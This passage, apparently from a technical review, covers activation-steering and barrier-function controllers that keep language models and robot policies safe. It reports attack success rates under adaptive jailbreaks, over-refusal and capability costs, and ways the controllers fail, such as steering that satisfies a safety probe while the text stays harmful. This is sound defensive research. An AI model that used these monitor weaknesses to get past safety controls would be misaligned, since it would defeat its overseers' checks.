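| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

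BarrierSteer almost eliminated the known attacks. Results against the adaptive attack varied widely, and the improvement on Gemma may not be real, because the standard deviation over five runs was 23 percentage points and the figure of 53 per cent is the lowest from seven settings of $\alpha$. The other six settings gave between 64 and 73 per cent. The improvements on the other three models were much larger, with standard deviations below 3 points.

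The results depend heavily on $\alpha$. Tran and colleagues write that they used $\alpha = 0.01$ for these results, but in their own comparison of settings, the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama2 match $\alpha = 0.1$. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73 per cent of the time on Gemma, 61 per cent on Ministral and 19 per cent on Llama2. Qwen's figures do come from 0.01, and a stronger setting damages that model badly:

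| $\alpha$ on Qwen2-1.5B | Known attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless questions refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 69.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

Even the weakest setting stops nearly all the known attacks, because as $\alpha$ approaches zero the controller must still cancel any motion that lowers $B$ once a score is negative. The value of $\alpha$ determines only the extra push towards safety. That push helps against the adaptive attack, but on Qwen, increasing it soon makes the model refuse most harmless questions.

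Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 24.9 to about 13 even at $\alpha = 0.001$, so the extra push cannot be the main cause. SaP, activation addition and projecting out a direction also lowered the score to between 12 and 13 when applied at the same layer. Something these interventions share may be responsible, but Tran and colleagues do not identify it.

SaP, with a safety module of similar size, reduced the success rate of known attacks to 8.0 per cent on Gemma and 23.9 per cent on Ministral. To test whether BarrierSteer's advantage came only from detecting danger, Tran and colleagues used its networks on Gemma to trigger fixed interventions instead. Known attacks then succeeded 18.2 per cent of the time with a fixed steering vector and 12.5 per cent with a direction projected out, while none succeeded against BarrierSteer. The direction and size of BarrierSteer's correction therefore also matter.

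The closed-form correction is also fast, taking 2.4 ms per steered token with Qwen on an H200 GPU, compared with 191 ms for SaP with 100 optimisation steps. Generating a full set of test replies took 35 seconds without steering, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

### Composing fourteen barriers

If barriers can be combined after training, a developer could add one for a newly discovered risk without retraining the rest. Tran and colleagues tested this on Qwen with 14 separately trained barriers, one for each risk category, such as fraud or private information. The unsteered model gave harmful replies to 22.8 per cent of the test prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7 per cent on average, and all 14 together to 0.9 per cent.

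The composed result is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears. It used $\kappa = 0.01$, which makes $B$ a poor approximation of the minimum. If all 14 scores are zero, $B$ is $-100 \ln 14 \approx -264$. Unless the networks' outputs are in the hundreds, the controller therefore computes a very large violation and pushes the activations very hard. With $\kappa$ between 2 and 50, $B$ is much closer to the true minimum, but harmful replies rose to between 7.6 and 9.0 per cent, worse than the average single barrier. The low rate may therefore be due more to the strength of the push than to combining the barriers accurately. The experiment also used $\alpha = 1$, the setting at which Qwen refused 77 per cent of harmless questions in the main tests, and Tran and colleagues report neither over-refusal nor general ability for the composed barrier.

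### A margin inside the boundary

The barrier condition allows a score to sink as close to zero as it likes, so a small error in the classifier or the controller can make a nominally safe state unsafe. Singh and colleagues therefore extended the first-token filter in October 2026 to enforce a margin $\varepsilon$. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as the score $b$ approaches the margin:

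$$V(b) = \log \frac{b}{b - \varepsilon}, \qquad \dot V \le -\beta\left(V(b) - V(b_c)\right).$$

Here $b_c$ is a target score above $\varepsilon$, and $\beta$ sets the speed of recovery. Since $V$ falls as $b$ rises, the condition amounts to a minimum rate of change for the score:

$$\dot b \ge w(b) = \beta\, \frac{V(b) - V(b_c)}{\lvert V'(b) \rvert}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $b_c = 0.3$ and $\beta = 2$, a score of 0.15 must rise at a rate of at least 0.10. An ordinary barrier with $\alpha = 1$ would allow the same score to fall at a rate of up to 0.15. A score of 0.4, which is above the target, may fall at a rate of up to 0.28.

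The relative degree is still two, so the controller cannot set $\dot b$ directly. Instead, it enforces $\dot\sigma \ge -\mu(\sigma)$ on the surplus $\sigma = \dot b - w(b)$, where $\mu$ is an increasing function with $\mu(0) = 0$. If the surplus starts at or above zero, it stays at or above zero, and Singh and colleagues prove that the score then never falls below its initial value or $b_c$, whichever is lower. A score that starts below $b_c$ must already be rising at the required rate, so the theorem does not cover prompts where it starts below $b_c$ and falls.

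The proof requires surjectivity and nondegeneracy throughout a region $\mathcal{D}$, and it applies only while the state remains there. $\mathcal{D}$ cannot include every state, because a smooth toxicity score on a closed ellipsoid has a maximum and a minimum, and its gradient is zero at both. For a particular model, a developer would have to check surjectivity at the actual weights, for every state in $\mathcal{D}$ and every depth.

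The proof also assumes that the controller can make corrections of any size. The length of a correction is the shortfall in the constraint divided by the strength of the controller's influence, so if that influence falls from 1 to 0.01, the same shortfall requires a correction 100 times as long. The required length grows without bound near states where the influence vanishes, and Singh and colleagues claim no guarantee for a controller with limited inputs.

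A margin can compensate for a classifier that is not smooth enough for the theory. If a smooth substitute differs from the original by at most 0.03 everywhere and the filter keeps a margin of 0.10 on the substitute, the original score has a margin of at least 0.07. Proving such a bound on the difference would be difficult for a neural classifier.

Singh and colleagues tested their filter on a transformer with two tokens on a circle and a single attention head. They compared it with the earlier first-token barrier over 150 runs, then added adversarially chosen disturbances of limited size in sets of 40 runs. The score is zero at the toxicity threshold, and the margin is 0.1.

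| Measure | Ordinary barrier | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the threshold | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Root-mean-square (RMS) control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Runs that broke the margin, no disturbance | Not applicable | 1.3% |
| Runs that crossed the threshold, disturbance up to 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Runs that broke the margin, disturbance up to 0.10 | Not applicable | 42% |
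| Runs that crossed the threshold, disturbance up to 0.20 | 78% | 65% |

Without a disturbance, neither filter crossed the threshold. The new filter stayed much further from it but used 56 times the control effort. A real model might not remain coherent under pushes of that relative size, and a two-token simulation cannot test this. The runs with a disturbance omitted the extra tightening that the theory prescribes for a known disturbance, so a tightened filter might do better.

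### Continuous proofs and discrete steps

Two of the 150 undisturbed runs broke a margin that the theorem guarantees for every run. The theorem assumes that the controller updates its input continuously, but the program computes an input and holds it until the next step. Singh and colleagues consider this a plausible cause, particularly because the constraint changes very rapidly near the margin, but they have not yet confirmed it with smaller steps.

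In a simulation, smaller steps are an available remedy, but a first-token filter on a deployed 32-layer model would have at most 32 chances to act in each pass. A proof for such a model has to use a discrete condition. Ravula and Ramesh, who plan the movements of a robot arm in a learned latent space, use

$$b(h_{k+1}) \ge (1 - \alpha \Delta t)\, b(h_k), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \Delta t \le 1.$$

The upper limit on $\alpha \Delta t$ applies only in discrete time. In the first example of this section, $\alpha = 1.5$ would allow the score to fall by 0.3 in one step, from 0.2 to $-0.1$.

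Curved boundaries cause a further error. Suppose the safe set is the unit disc, with $b = 1 - h_1^2 - h_2^2$, and the activation is at $(0.9, 0)$, where $b = 0.19$ and the gradient is $(-1.8, 0)$. A step of $(0, 0.6)$ is perpendicular to the gradient, so the linear approximation predicts no change in $b$ and the filter allows the step. But at the new activation, $(0.9, 0.6)$, $b = -0.17$, which is outside the safe set. A continuous controller would adjust its direction as the gradient changed, but a controller that takes one step per token cannot adjust partway through a step. BarrierSteer is exposed to this error because its boundaries are curved, while LiSeCo avoids it by using flat ones.

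Ravula and Ramesh tested a learned barrier on a robot arm, where a separate geometric simulator could check every plan exactly for collisions. Unlike BarrierSteer, they included a loss term that trains the network on transitions between states. With one fixed obstacle, 75.6 per cent of plans reached the target safely, 12 percentage points more than with the best of 35 collision classifiers. With random obstacles, success fell to 33.0 per cent. They attribute the drop to training on transitions from a planner that ignored obstacles, since the corrected planner visits different states. BarrierSteer's networks likewise learn from the activations of an unsteered model, but later have to score activations that earlier corrections have influenced.

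### What each guarantee assumes

The methods' claims differ in what they cover, and tests on real language models have checked few of the assumptions behind them.

| Method | What the proof covers | Main assumptions | Checked on a real language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSeCo | The probe's estimate stays at or below $p$ at each layer | The probe measures toxicity accurately | Yes; the bound failed for toxic text on Llama and Pythia |
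| SaP, as tested by Tran and colleagues | No exact guarantee, since the search only penalises violations | The facets separate safe from harmful features | Attack tests only |
| First-token filter | The last token's score stays below the threshold during a pass | Continuous depth, smooth classifier, surjectivity, nondegeneracy, unlimited input | No |
| BarrierSteer | One correction reduces the violation at layer 20 | $\dot h = u$ holds over one step, and the learned scores match real harm | Attack tests on four models, but no direct test of the step |
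| Barrier Lyapunov filter | The score also keeps a set margin | As for the first-token filter, plus a suitable initial rate of change | No; only a two-token simulation |

A developer could easily check BarrierSteer's step by recording $B$ before and after every correction and counting how often it becomes non-negative, or at least shrinks as Theorem 1 predicts. Certifying a first-token filter would be far harder, because the developer would have to show that a determinant is nonzero throughout a continuous region in which every token contributes thousands of dimensions.

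## How learned controllers are trained

BarrierSteer learns its safety scores from labelled replies but computes each correction with a formula. A controller can also learn how to choose the correction. It can have up to three learned parts: a safety score, which rates the current state; a value function, which predicts how safe later states will be; and a policy, which chooses the intervention. Training a safety score requires labelled states, and training a value function requires records of what followed each state. Training a policy usually requires trials in which it intervenes and the developer measures the result.

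### Acting on the future margin

Let $\ell(x)$ be the safety margin of state $x$, negative in case of failure, and let $x'$ be the next state after intervention $u$. The best worst-case margin that a controller can still secure satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\left(\ell(x),\; \max_u V(x')\right).$$

The maximum selects the best intervention, and the minimum is the lowest margin along the trajectory. If $V(x) \ge 0$, some sequence of interventions avoids failure from $x$ onwards. An exact solution would therefore give the controlled invariant set as the states where $V(x) \ge 0$.

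Suppose a reply has a margin of 0.5 and the controller can push it towards one of two next sentences. The first, a friendly promise to explain everything, has a margin of 0.8, but every continuation leads to a margin of $-0.4$. The second, a curt warning, has a margin of 0.3, which stays at 0.3 afterwards. A controller that uses only the margin of the next state chooses the promise. The recursion gives the promise a value of $-0.4$ and the warning a value of 0.3, so a controller that uses the recursion chooses the warning, and $V(x) = \min(0.5,\, 0.3) = 0.3$.

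In a conversation, the user also affects the next state. If $d$ is the user's next message and the controller has to act before seeing it, the cautious version is

$$V(x) = \min\left(\ell(x),\; \max_u \min_d V(x')\right).$$

If some follow-up to the warning would force the margin down to $-0.2$, the warning's value is now only $-0.2$. A plain refusal that keeps a margin of 0.1 after any message becomes the best choice. If $d$ can be any text, refusal may be the only safe choice in many harmless conversations, so in practice the designer has to restrict $d$ to plausible messages, as Hu and colleagues do in their filter for multi-turn attacks.

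### Learning the recursion from recorded runs

Nobody can solve these equations exactly for a language model, so developers train a network to satisfy them approximately. They record many runs and adjust the network's output at each state towards a target computed from its own output at the next state. At the last state of a run, the target is the final margin.

The plain recursion can have false solutions. If a state with a margin of 0.3 leads back to itself, the equation becomes $V = \min(0.3,\, V)$, which holds for $V = 0.3$ but also for $V = -5$. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, and Karnik and Bansal therefore use a discounted version. Without the choice of intervention, it reads

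$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \min\left(\ell(x),\, V(x')\right), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

This equation has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it, but distant failures count for less. If the margin is 0.5 until a failure, where it drops to $-0.4$, the value $n$ steps before the failure is $0.5 - 0.9\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is negative only for the last five steps before the failure, so a controller with a threshold of zero gets at most five tokens of warning. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it gets at most 58, but errors in the network's estimates also carry further back.

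### Expected reward in RE-Control

*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RE-Control, the first value-based controller for activations. Its value function predicts an average reward rather than a minimum. Only the finished reply receives a reward, so the function satisfies $V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]$ until the last token, where it equals the reward. The function can therefore rate a reply highly even if it contains a harmful passage, provided that the whole text earns a good reward.

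Kong and colleagues sampled several replies to each training prompt in HH-RLHF, a set of 161,000 prompts with preferred and rejected answers. A reward model scored the replies, and a network with two or three layers learned to predict the score from the hidden states. At each token, the controller starts from $u = 0$ and repeats

$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\, \nabla_s V(s + u)$$

a few times with a small step size $\eta$. There is no separate policy network, because the gradient of the value function determines the push.

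In these experiments, the controller changed only the output of the last layer. Later tokens never attend to that output, so the intervention affects later text only through the choice of the next token. RE-Control therefore resembles methods that reweight token probabilities, although it is much faster than those Kong and colleagues tested.

GPT-4 judged replies from Vicuna-7B better than the dataset's preferred answers in 57.6 per cent of cases without steering, 64.3 per cent with a fixed vector and 75.6 per cent with RE-Control. Controlled decoding, which uses a learned scorer to adjust token probabilities, reached 74.6 per cent, three fewer wins than RE-Control on 300 prompts, but it took 32 hours to generate the test replies and RE-Control took 51 minutes. On Falcon-7B, RE-Control raised the win rate from 42.3 to 58.0 per cent. When Kong and colleagues increased the size or number of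 RE-Control's updates too far, measures of coherence and variety fell almost to zero. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) adds pairs of preferred and rejected answers to the value function's training data and reports consistent improvements over RE-Control.

### Latent reachability

Karnik and Bansal's BRT-Align predicts the worst future margin of the unsteered model, so it omits the maximum over interventions. Training therefore requires no trial interventions, but the method can classify a state as unrecoverable when a later intervention would still correct it.

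The prompts came from BeaverTails, which has about 301,000 training prompts covering 14 kinds of harm, and each of five models completed them. A network with one hidden layer of 16,384 units learned to predict values from the layer-20 activations. One version uses the discounted recursion. A simpler version trains the network to predict the final margin at every token, which amounts to giving each token its reply's label.

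On Llama2-7B, the recursive version of BRT-Align detected 98 per cent of offensive completions and cleared 75 per cent of harmless ones. The simpler version detected 96 per cent and cleared 84 per cent. SaP flagged nearly everything, while RE-Control's value function flagged almost nothing. Badly placed thresholds may explain some of the baselines' poor results, since a function can rank states well even if zero is the wrong cutoff. About 14 per cent of Llama2-7B's BeaverTails replies are offensive, so only about 39 per cent of the recursive version's alarms would be correct at that rate.

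The recursive version first raised a correct alarm after 7 to 12 tokens on average, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29 for the simpler version. Karnik and Bansal report that it warned, on average, 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful completion. They tested steering only on prompts that had led to offensive replies. The table gives the percentage of these replies that became inoffensive, averaged over three datasets.

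| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align, final margin | BRT-Align, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7 | 33.4 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 19.0 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6 | 38.0 | 66.5 | 69.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9 | 16.9 | 28.6 | 54.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3 | 40.4 | 61.0 | 67.4 |

The recursion made a large difference only on Falcon. BRT-Align was also faster than both baselines because it samples pushes instead of computing gradients. But the classifier that supplied the training margins also graded the results, so the table measures how well the controller satisfies that classifier. Replies also became less related to their prompts, especially on Qwen and Ministral. In one example, the steered Llama2-7B avoided a disturbing passage by generating a question about how it would feel to be in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm". The classifier scores this reply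 as a success even though it is hardly useful.

### Corrective actions instead of refusals

Refusing to act does not help when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, because the car keeps moving. Pandya and colleagues trained a guardrail, ReGuard, to replace a dangerous action with a better one. ReGuard changes the agent's output rather than its activations, but the same recursive method could train a controller that intervenes on activations.

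ReGuard is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that learns a value $Q(z, a)$ for each action $a$, where $z$ encodes a text description of the situation. The value is the lowest safety margin that will follow if the agent takes the action and ReGuard then chooses the safest actions available. ReGuard allows an action if its value is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest value. It was trained in a simulator with double deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The simulator provided the margin, so training did not need a classifier to judge the text.

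In the main test, an agent drove past obstacles by steering left, steering right or going straight. The margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The table shows the results for each controller driving by itself.

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned filter with access to the exact simulator state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained on single actions, labelled by that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
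| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on single actions, labelled by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Training on single actions works almost as well as the full recursion if the labels already account for long-term consequences. Without such labels, the success rate nearly halves. GPT-5 is now an old model, so its result is weak evidence of what current models could do without training.

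Pandya and colleagues then used the guardrails to supervise other agents. They trained one comparison monitor to predict whether the next action would cause a collision. When this monitor stopped the car, the agents reached the goal no more often than without it. Having the second policy in the table take over instead barely helped, although that policy had driven well by itself, because even a good driver could not avoid a collision that was one step away. ReGuard intervened earlier and achieved the highest success rate with all the agents tested.

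ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. It flagged as dangerous only 56 per cent of the actions from which its corrections later failed. Its training also averages over possible next observations. Pandya and colleagues mention a cautious minimax version for cases where the true state is uncertain, but did not train it.

In a shopping task, the guardrail could remove five items from a cart to keep it under a 50-dollar budget. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, while ReGuard's base model, without training, succeeded from five. In a third task, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by another language model, and the failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. When the driver heeded only urgent advice, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. The advice task measured persuasion more than foresight, because ReGuard was given the correct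 manoeuvre in its prompt.

### From outcomes to a steering vector

Reinforcement learning can also produce a fixed vector. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) starts from a weakness of the difference of means. If two runs are identical until a decision, their activations just before it are the same, so subtracting one from the other gives zero. Any difference comes from later states, which reflect the decision but did not cause it. Language models have the same problem when a developer samples one harmful and one harmless reply to the same prompt, because the activation before the first reply token is identical.

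Their method asks instead how the activation $h$ would have to change to make each chosen action $a$ more likely, and weights the answer by the outcome:

$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[(G - b)\, \nabla_h \log \pi(a \mid o)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ gives the model's action probabilities after observation $o$, $G$ is the total reward that followed, and $b$ is a typical reward against which $G$ is compared. Suppose the activation has two entries, which are the logits of two equally likely actions. The gradient is $(0.5, -0.5)$ for the first action and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ for the second. If the first led to a reward of 1 and the second to $-1$, with $b = 0$, the average is $v = (0.5, -0.5)$. Adding $v$ to the activation makes the first action more likely, whereas the difference of means at that decision is zero.

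The strength $\alpha$ follows from a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far the action probabilities may move, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{v^\top F v}},$$

where $F$ is the average of $gg^\top$ for the gradients $g = \nabla_h \log \pi(a \mid o)$. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $v^\top F v = 0.8$, the strength is 0.5. The formula relies on a local approximation, so it becomes unreliable for large changes.

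In a small grid with two routes to a goal, an unsteered policy took the upper route 43 per cent of the time. Policy gradient steering raised this to 82 per cent, and fine-tuning to 86 per cent, while contrastive activation addition left it at 41 per cent. Poupart and colleagues trained separate vectors for three chess tactics, using 40 puzzles for each. Applying all three vectors together improved the model's predictions of the correct moves about as much as combining three fine-tunings, with 1,152 stored numbers instead of 663,552. Predictions for each tactic improved more with all three vectors than with that tactic's vector alone, but part of the extra improvement may come from stronger steering overall, since the researchers did not rescale the combination.

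The experiments covered grids, chess and simulated football, so the method's value for language models is still untested. Training uses outcomes, but the finished vector is open loop, meaning it is applied without feedback.

### Robots and measurable collisions

Simulators can record a robot's failures exactly, which is not possible for most text. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) used such records in *Latent Activation Editing* to make a trained quadrotor policy safer without changing its weights. They ran the policy in simulation and labelled an activation unsafe if a collision followed within a set number of steps. They then trained a classifier to recognise unsafe activations, and a second network, using only runs that ended in collisions, to predict the activation a few steps later.

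When the classifier raises an alarm, the controller replaces the current activation with this prediction. The policy then responds as if the obstacle were closer and turns away earlier. On 2,600 simulated layouts in which the original policy had crashed at least once, the method reduced total collisions by nearly 90 per cent. Because the original policy had crashed in all of these layouts, almost any disturbance would probably prevent some crashes, but the predicted activations also did better than several other edits on the same layouts.

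The group's later method learns the edits by trial and error. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then select the features most correlated with the desired behaviour. At each step, a small policy sets a factor $m_j$ and an offset $c_j$ for each selected feature $f_j$, and replaces $f_j$ with $m_j f_j + c_j$. They train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The reward favours the desired behaviour and penalises crashes.

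The table gives results for eight quadrotors over 1,000 layouts per task.

| Task | Measure | Before | After | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a speed profile | Velocity error (m/s) | 0.322 | 0.085 | 99.0% → 98.7% |
| Fly in formation | Relative distance error | 0.280 | 0.086 | 99.5% → 98.5% |
| Avoid cameras | Sightings per episode | 3,597 | 1,151 | 99.1% → 96.5% |

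With the controller, the fleet learned to avoid cameras, which were absent from its original training. It mostly kept its ability to navigate, but the share of episodes with a collision tripled in the formation task, from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, and nearly quadrupled in the camera task. A version of the controller that could only add offsets avoided cameras almost as well, but 54 per cent of its episodes had a collision. In a safety controller, such side effects would matter more than the average improvement, and they are easy to see here because collisions can be counted exactly.

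Vision-language-action models generate tokens, as chatbots do, to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO to train a controller that sets the activations of ten neurons in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, to make a robot arm move higher or faster. The controller receives those activations, their latest change, its own previous output and the time elapsed. The reward depends on both the arm's height or speed and completion of the task.

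On four sets of simulated tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time without steering. Strong fixed steering cut this to 27.4 per cent for height and 1.8 per cent for speed, while the learned controller raised it to 73.9 and 76.1 per cent. But the learned controller hardly changed the movements it was meant to control. Averaged over the four sets, the arm moved at 14.2 cm/s and at a height of 79 cm both with and without it. Babu and colleagues also used measures that discount the slow grasping phases, and these barely changed either. On a separate benchmark, the controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s, and success rose from 40 to 49 per cent. When a reward combines two goals, a developer has to check each separately, because the controller may improve one and neglect the other.

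### What learning adds to the formulas, and what it costs

Learned controllers can plan further ahead than Activation-LQR, which plans over one pass through the layers, or BarrierSteer, which corrects one token at a time. A value function can cover the rest of a reply, or every step of a shopping task until checkout. Learned policies can also coordinate several features whose effects interact. Their reward can include any outcome the developer can measure, whereas LQR needs a target and a quadratic cost, and a barrier needs a differentiable score.

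The formulas need much less data. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) built an LQR controller for robot models that predict future images along with actions. The controller requires paired examples and Jacobians, but no reward or trial interventions. It made one such model, Cosmos-Policy, more robust to moved cameras, changed gripper positions and noisy images. The approach depends on finding directions that separate normal activations from disturbed ones. In another model, LingBot-VA, the two kinds of activations were hard to separate, and steering had little effect.

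Learned controllers still need good features. When Das and colleagues let their policy edit all 30 entries of the quadrotor activation directly, instead of selected autoencoder features, the formation error rose to 0.797, nearly three times that of the unsteered fleet. Small choices in training mattered as much. When PPO drew its edits from a Gaussian distribution instead of a bounded one, collision-free episodes fell from 98.5 to 2.6 per cent. Babu and colleagues had to start their policy from the output of a PID controller; without this, task success fell from 75 to 65 per cent. They also trained a new policy for every task, and ReGuard likewise handles only the safety rule it was trained on. A chatbot faces far more kinds of task than a robot arm, and nobody can reliably simulate what a user does with an answer.

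Solving the recursion exactly gives a guarantee, but a trained network only approximates the solution. If a developer could prove that the network's error never exceeds 0.1, every state with an estimated value of at least 0.1 would be recoverable. None of these methods provides such a bound, and Das and colleagues state that their edited system has no formal guarantee of safety or stability.

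## How learned controllers fail

A learned controller can work as its developer intended and still fail to prevent a harmful reply. The set of internal states it treats as safe may be wrong, or its interventions may improve the score without changing the model's behaviour. Steering can also move the model into states that the training data did not cover, and updating the model can change what a reading of its internal states means.

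### When a latent certificate transfers

Barrier functions for language models use a latent state, often a single activation, that is much smaller than the full state, which includes every stored key and value. An encoder maps the full state to the latent one. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out when a safety guarantee for the latent state also holds for the original system. Their test cases are a pole balanced on a cart and two vehicles that must not collide.

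Let $E$ be the encoder. A latent state $z$ belongs to the latent safe set only if no unsafe full state $x$ has $E(x) = z$. For example, suppose the full state is $(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_2$ between $-1$ and 1, it is unsafe when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, and the encoder keeps only $x_1$. A latent state of 0.5 could then come from $(0.5,\, 0)$, which is safe, or $(0.5,\, 0.8)$, which is unsafe. The latent safe set can therefore contain only values of zero or below, so many safe full states map to points outside it.

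The latent model must also predict the real system well. Let $f$ be the true update with the controller running and $f_z$ the latent model's version of it. Lutkus and colleagues require

$$\lVert E(f(x)) - f_z(E(x)) \rVert \le \gamma$$

for every relevant state $x$. Suppose the barrier $b$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and satisfies $b(f_z(z)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,b(z)$. Prediction errors can then lower the score by up to $L\gamma$ per step, while the barrier condition removes a share $\alpha$ of any violation. The two effects balance at $-L\gamma/\alpha$. The guarantee therefore transfers if every latent state with

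$$b(z) \ge -\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}$$

lies in the latent safe set. With $L = 2$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, states that score as low as $-0.2$ must still be safe. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the same prediction error requires a margin of 10, so a barrier that corrects gently needs a far more accurate model.

A finite set of labelled text cannot prove that either condition holds, because both must hold for every state. If a developer tests 10,000 unsafe replies and the barrier scores none of them as safe, the true rate of such mistakes is below about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That still allows about 300 mistakes in a million unsafe replies, and the estimate holds only for replies from the same source. The bound $\gamma$ is similarly hard to measure. Lutkus and colleagues define it by the largest error but train their latent model to minimise the average error. An average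 error of 0.05 could come from 999 perfect predictions and one that is off by 50.

A larger margin helps with small prediction errors, but it cannot separate states that the encoder has merged. Two conversations may have nearly the same layer-20 activation at one token, even though one is a chemistry lesson and in the other the user is about to return to an earlier request for a weapon. To distinguish them, the controller needs a latent state that includes activations from more layers and from earlier tokens.

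### Safe activations and unsafe text

Even a perfect barrier at layer 20 leaves the remaining layers and the sampling step unchecked. Suppose the barrier at that layer is $b = h_1$, and later layers give a harmful token the logit

$$s = 3\max(0,\, h_2 - 1) - 6h_1$$

relative to its only alternative. The activations $(0.5,\, 0)$ and $(0.5,\, 3)$ both score 0.5, which is safe. In the first case $s = -3$, and the harmful token has a probability of 5 per cent at temperature 1. In the second case $s = 3$, and the probability is 95 per cent, because a neuron above layer 20 reads a coordinate that the barrier ignores.

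Decoding settings also affect how often the harmful token appears. A controller that always picks the most likely token never produces the harmful one from the activation $(0.5,\, 0)$, but sampling at temperature 2 produces it 18 per cent of the time. A developer who validates a barrier with one decoding setting and deploys it with another has therefore not tested the deployed system.

The effect of an activation on the output also depends heavily on context. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 50 concepts, they computed the direction that most increased the probability of related words in a given context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. The best direction for one context kept at most 40 per cent of its alignment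 with the concept when applied in another, so a single safety direction is at best a compromise between contexts.

The remedy is to set the barrier's threshold using generated text. A developer can take states that the controller has scored as safe, sample several continuations from each with the deployed settings, and measure how many are harmful. If 3 per cent of continuations from states with $b \ge 0$ are harmful but only 0.1 per cent from states with $b \ge 0.4$, the threshold should be closer to 0.4. These rates apply to the tested prompts and don't guarantee safety, but they describe the text that users would read.

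### Raising the score without changing the behaviour

A controller that follows a classifier's gradient takes the shortest route to a better score, which may not pass through the behaviour at all. Let a reply be harmful whenever $h_1 > 0.5$, and let $h_2$ measure polite wording, which has no effect on harm. In the training data harmless replies were also more polite, so the classifier learned the safety score

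$$b(h) = -h_1 + 3h_2.$$

At $(1,\, 0)$ the score is $-1$. The smallest push that brings it to zero follows the gradient $(-1,\, 3)$ and leads to $(0.9,\, 0.3)$. The classifier now accepts this state, but $h_1$ has hardly moved and the reply is still harmful. A push to $(0.5,\, 0)$ would have prevented the harm, but that state scores $-0.5$, so the controller would treat it as unsafe. A rule that minimises the size of the correction is particularly prone to this error because it relies most on the features with the largest weights.

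Measurements on language models show a similar gap between controlling a probe and changing the text. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes and, like LiSeCo, applied the smallest push that would bring the probe to a target probability. Across four datasets, the probes reached extreme targets of 0.9999 or 0.0001 in essentially every test. They then used the same rule to steer film reviews and asked a judge model to rate the strength of the intended sentiment from 1 to 10. The average rose only modestly, from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with it.

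Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how the best direction for reading a concept differs from the best one for changing it. They used the family

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance of activations within each group. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction suited to classification, and as $\lambda$ grows the direction approaches $\Delta\mu$. They compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as $\Delta\mu$ did. For sentiment it steered about as well as $\Delta\mu$, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

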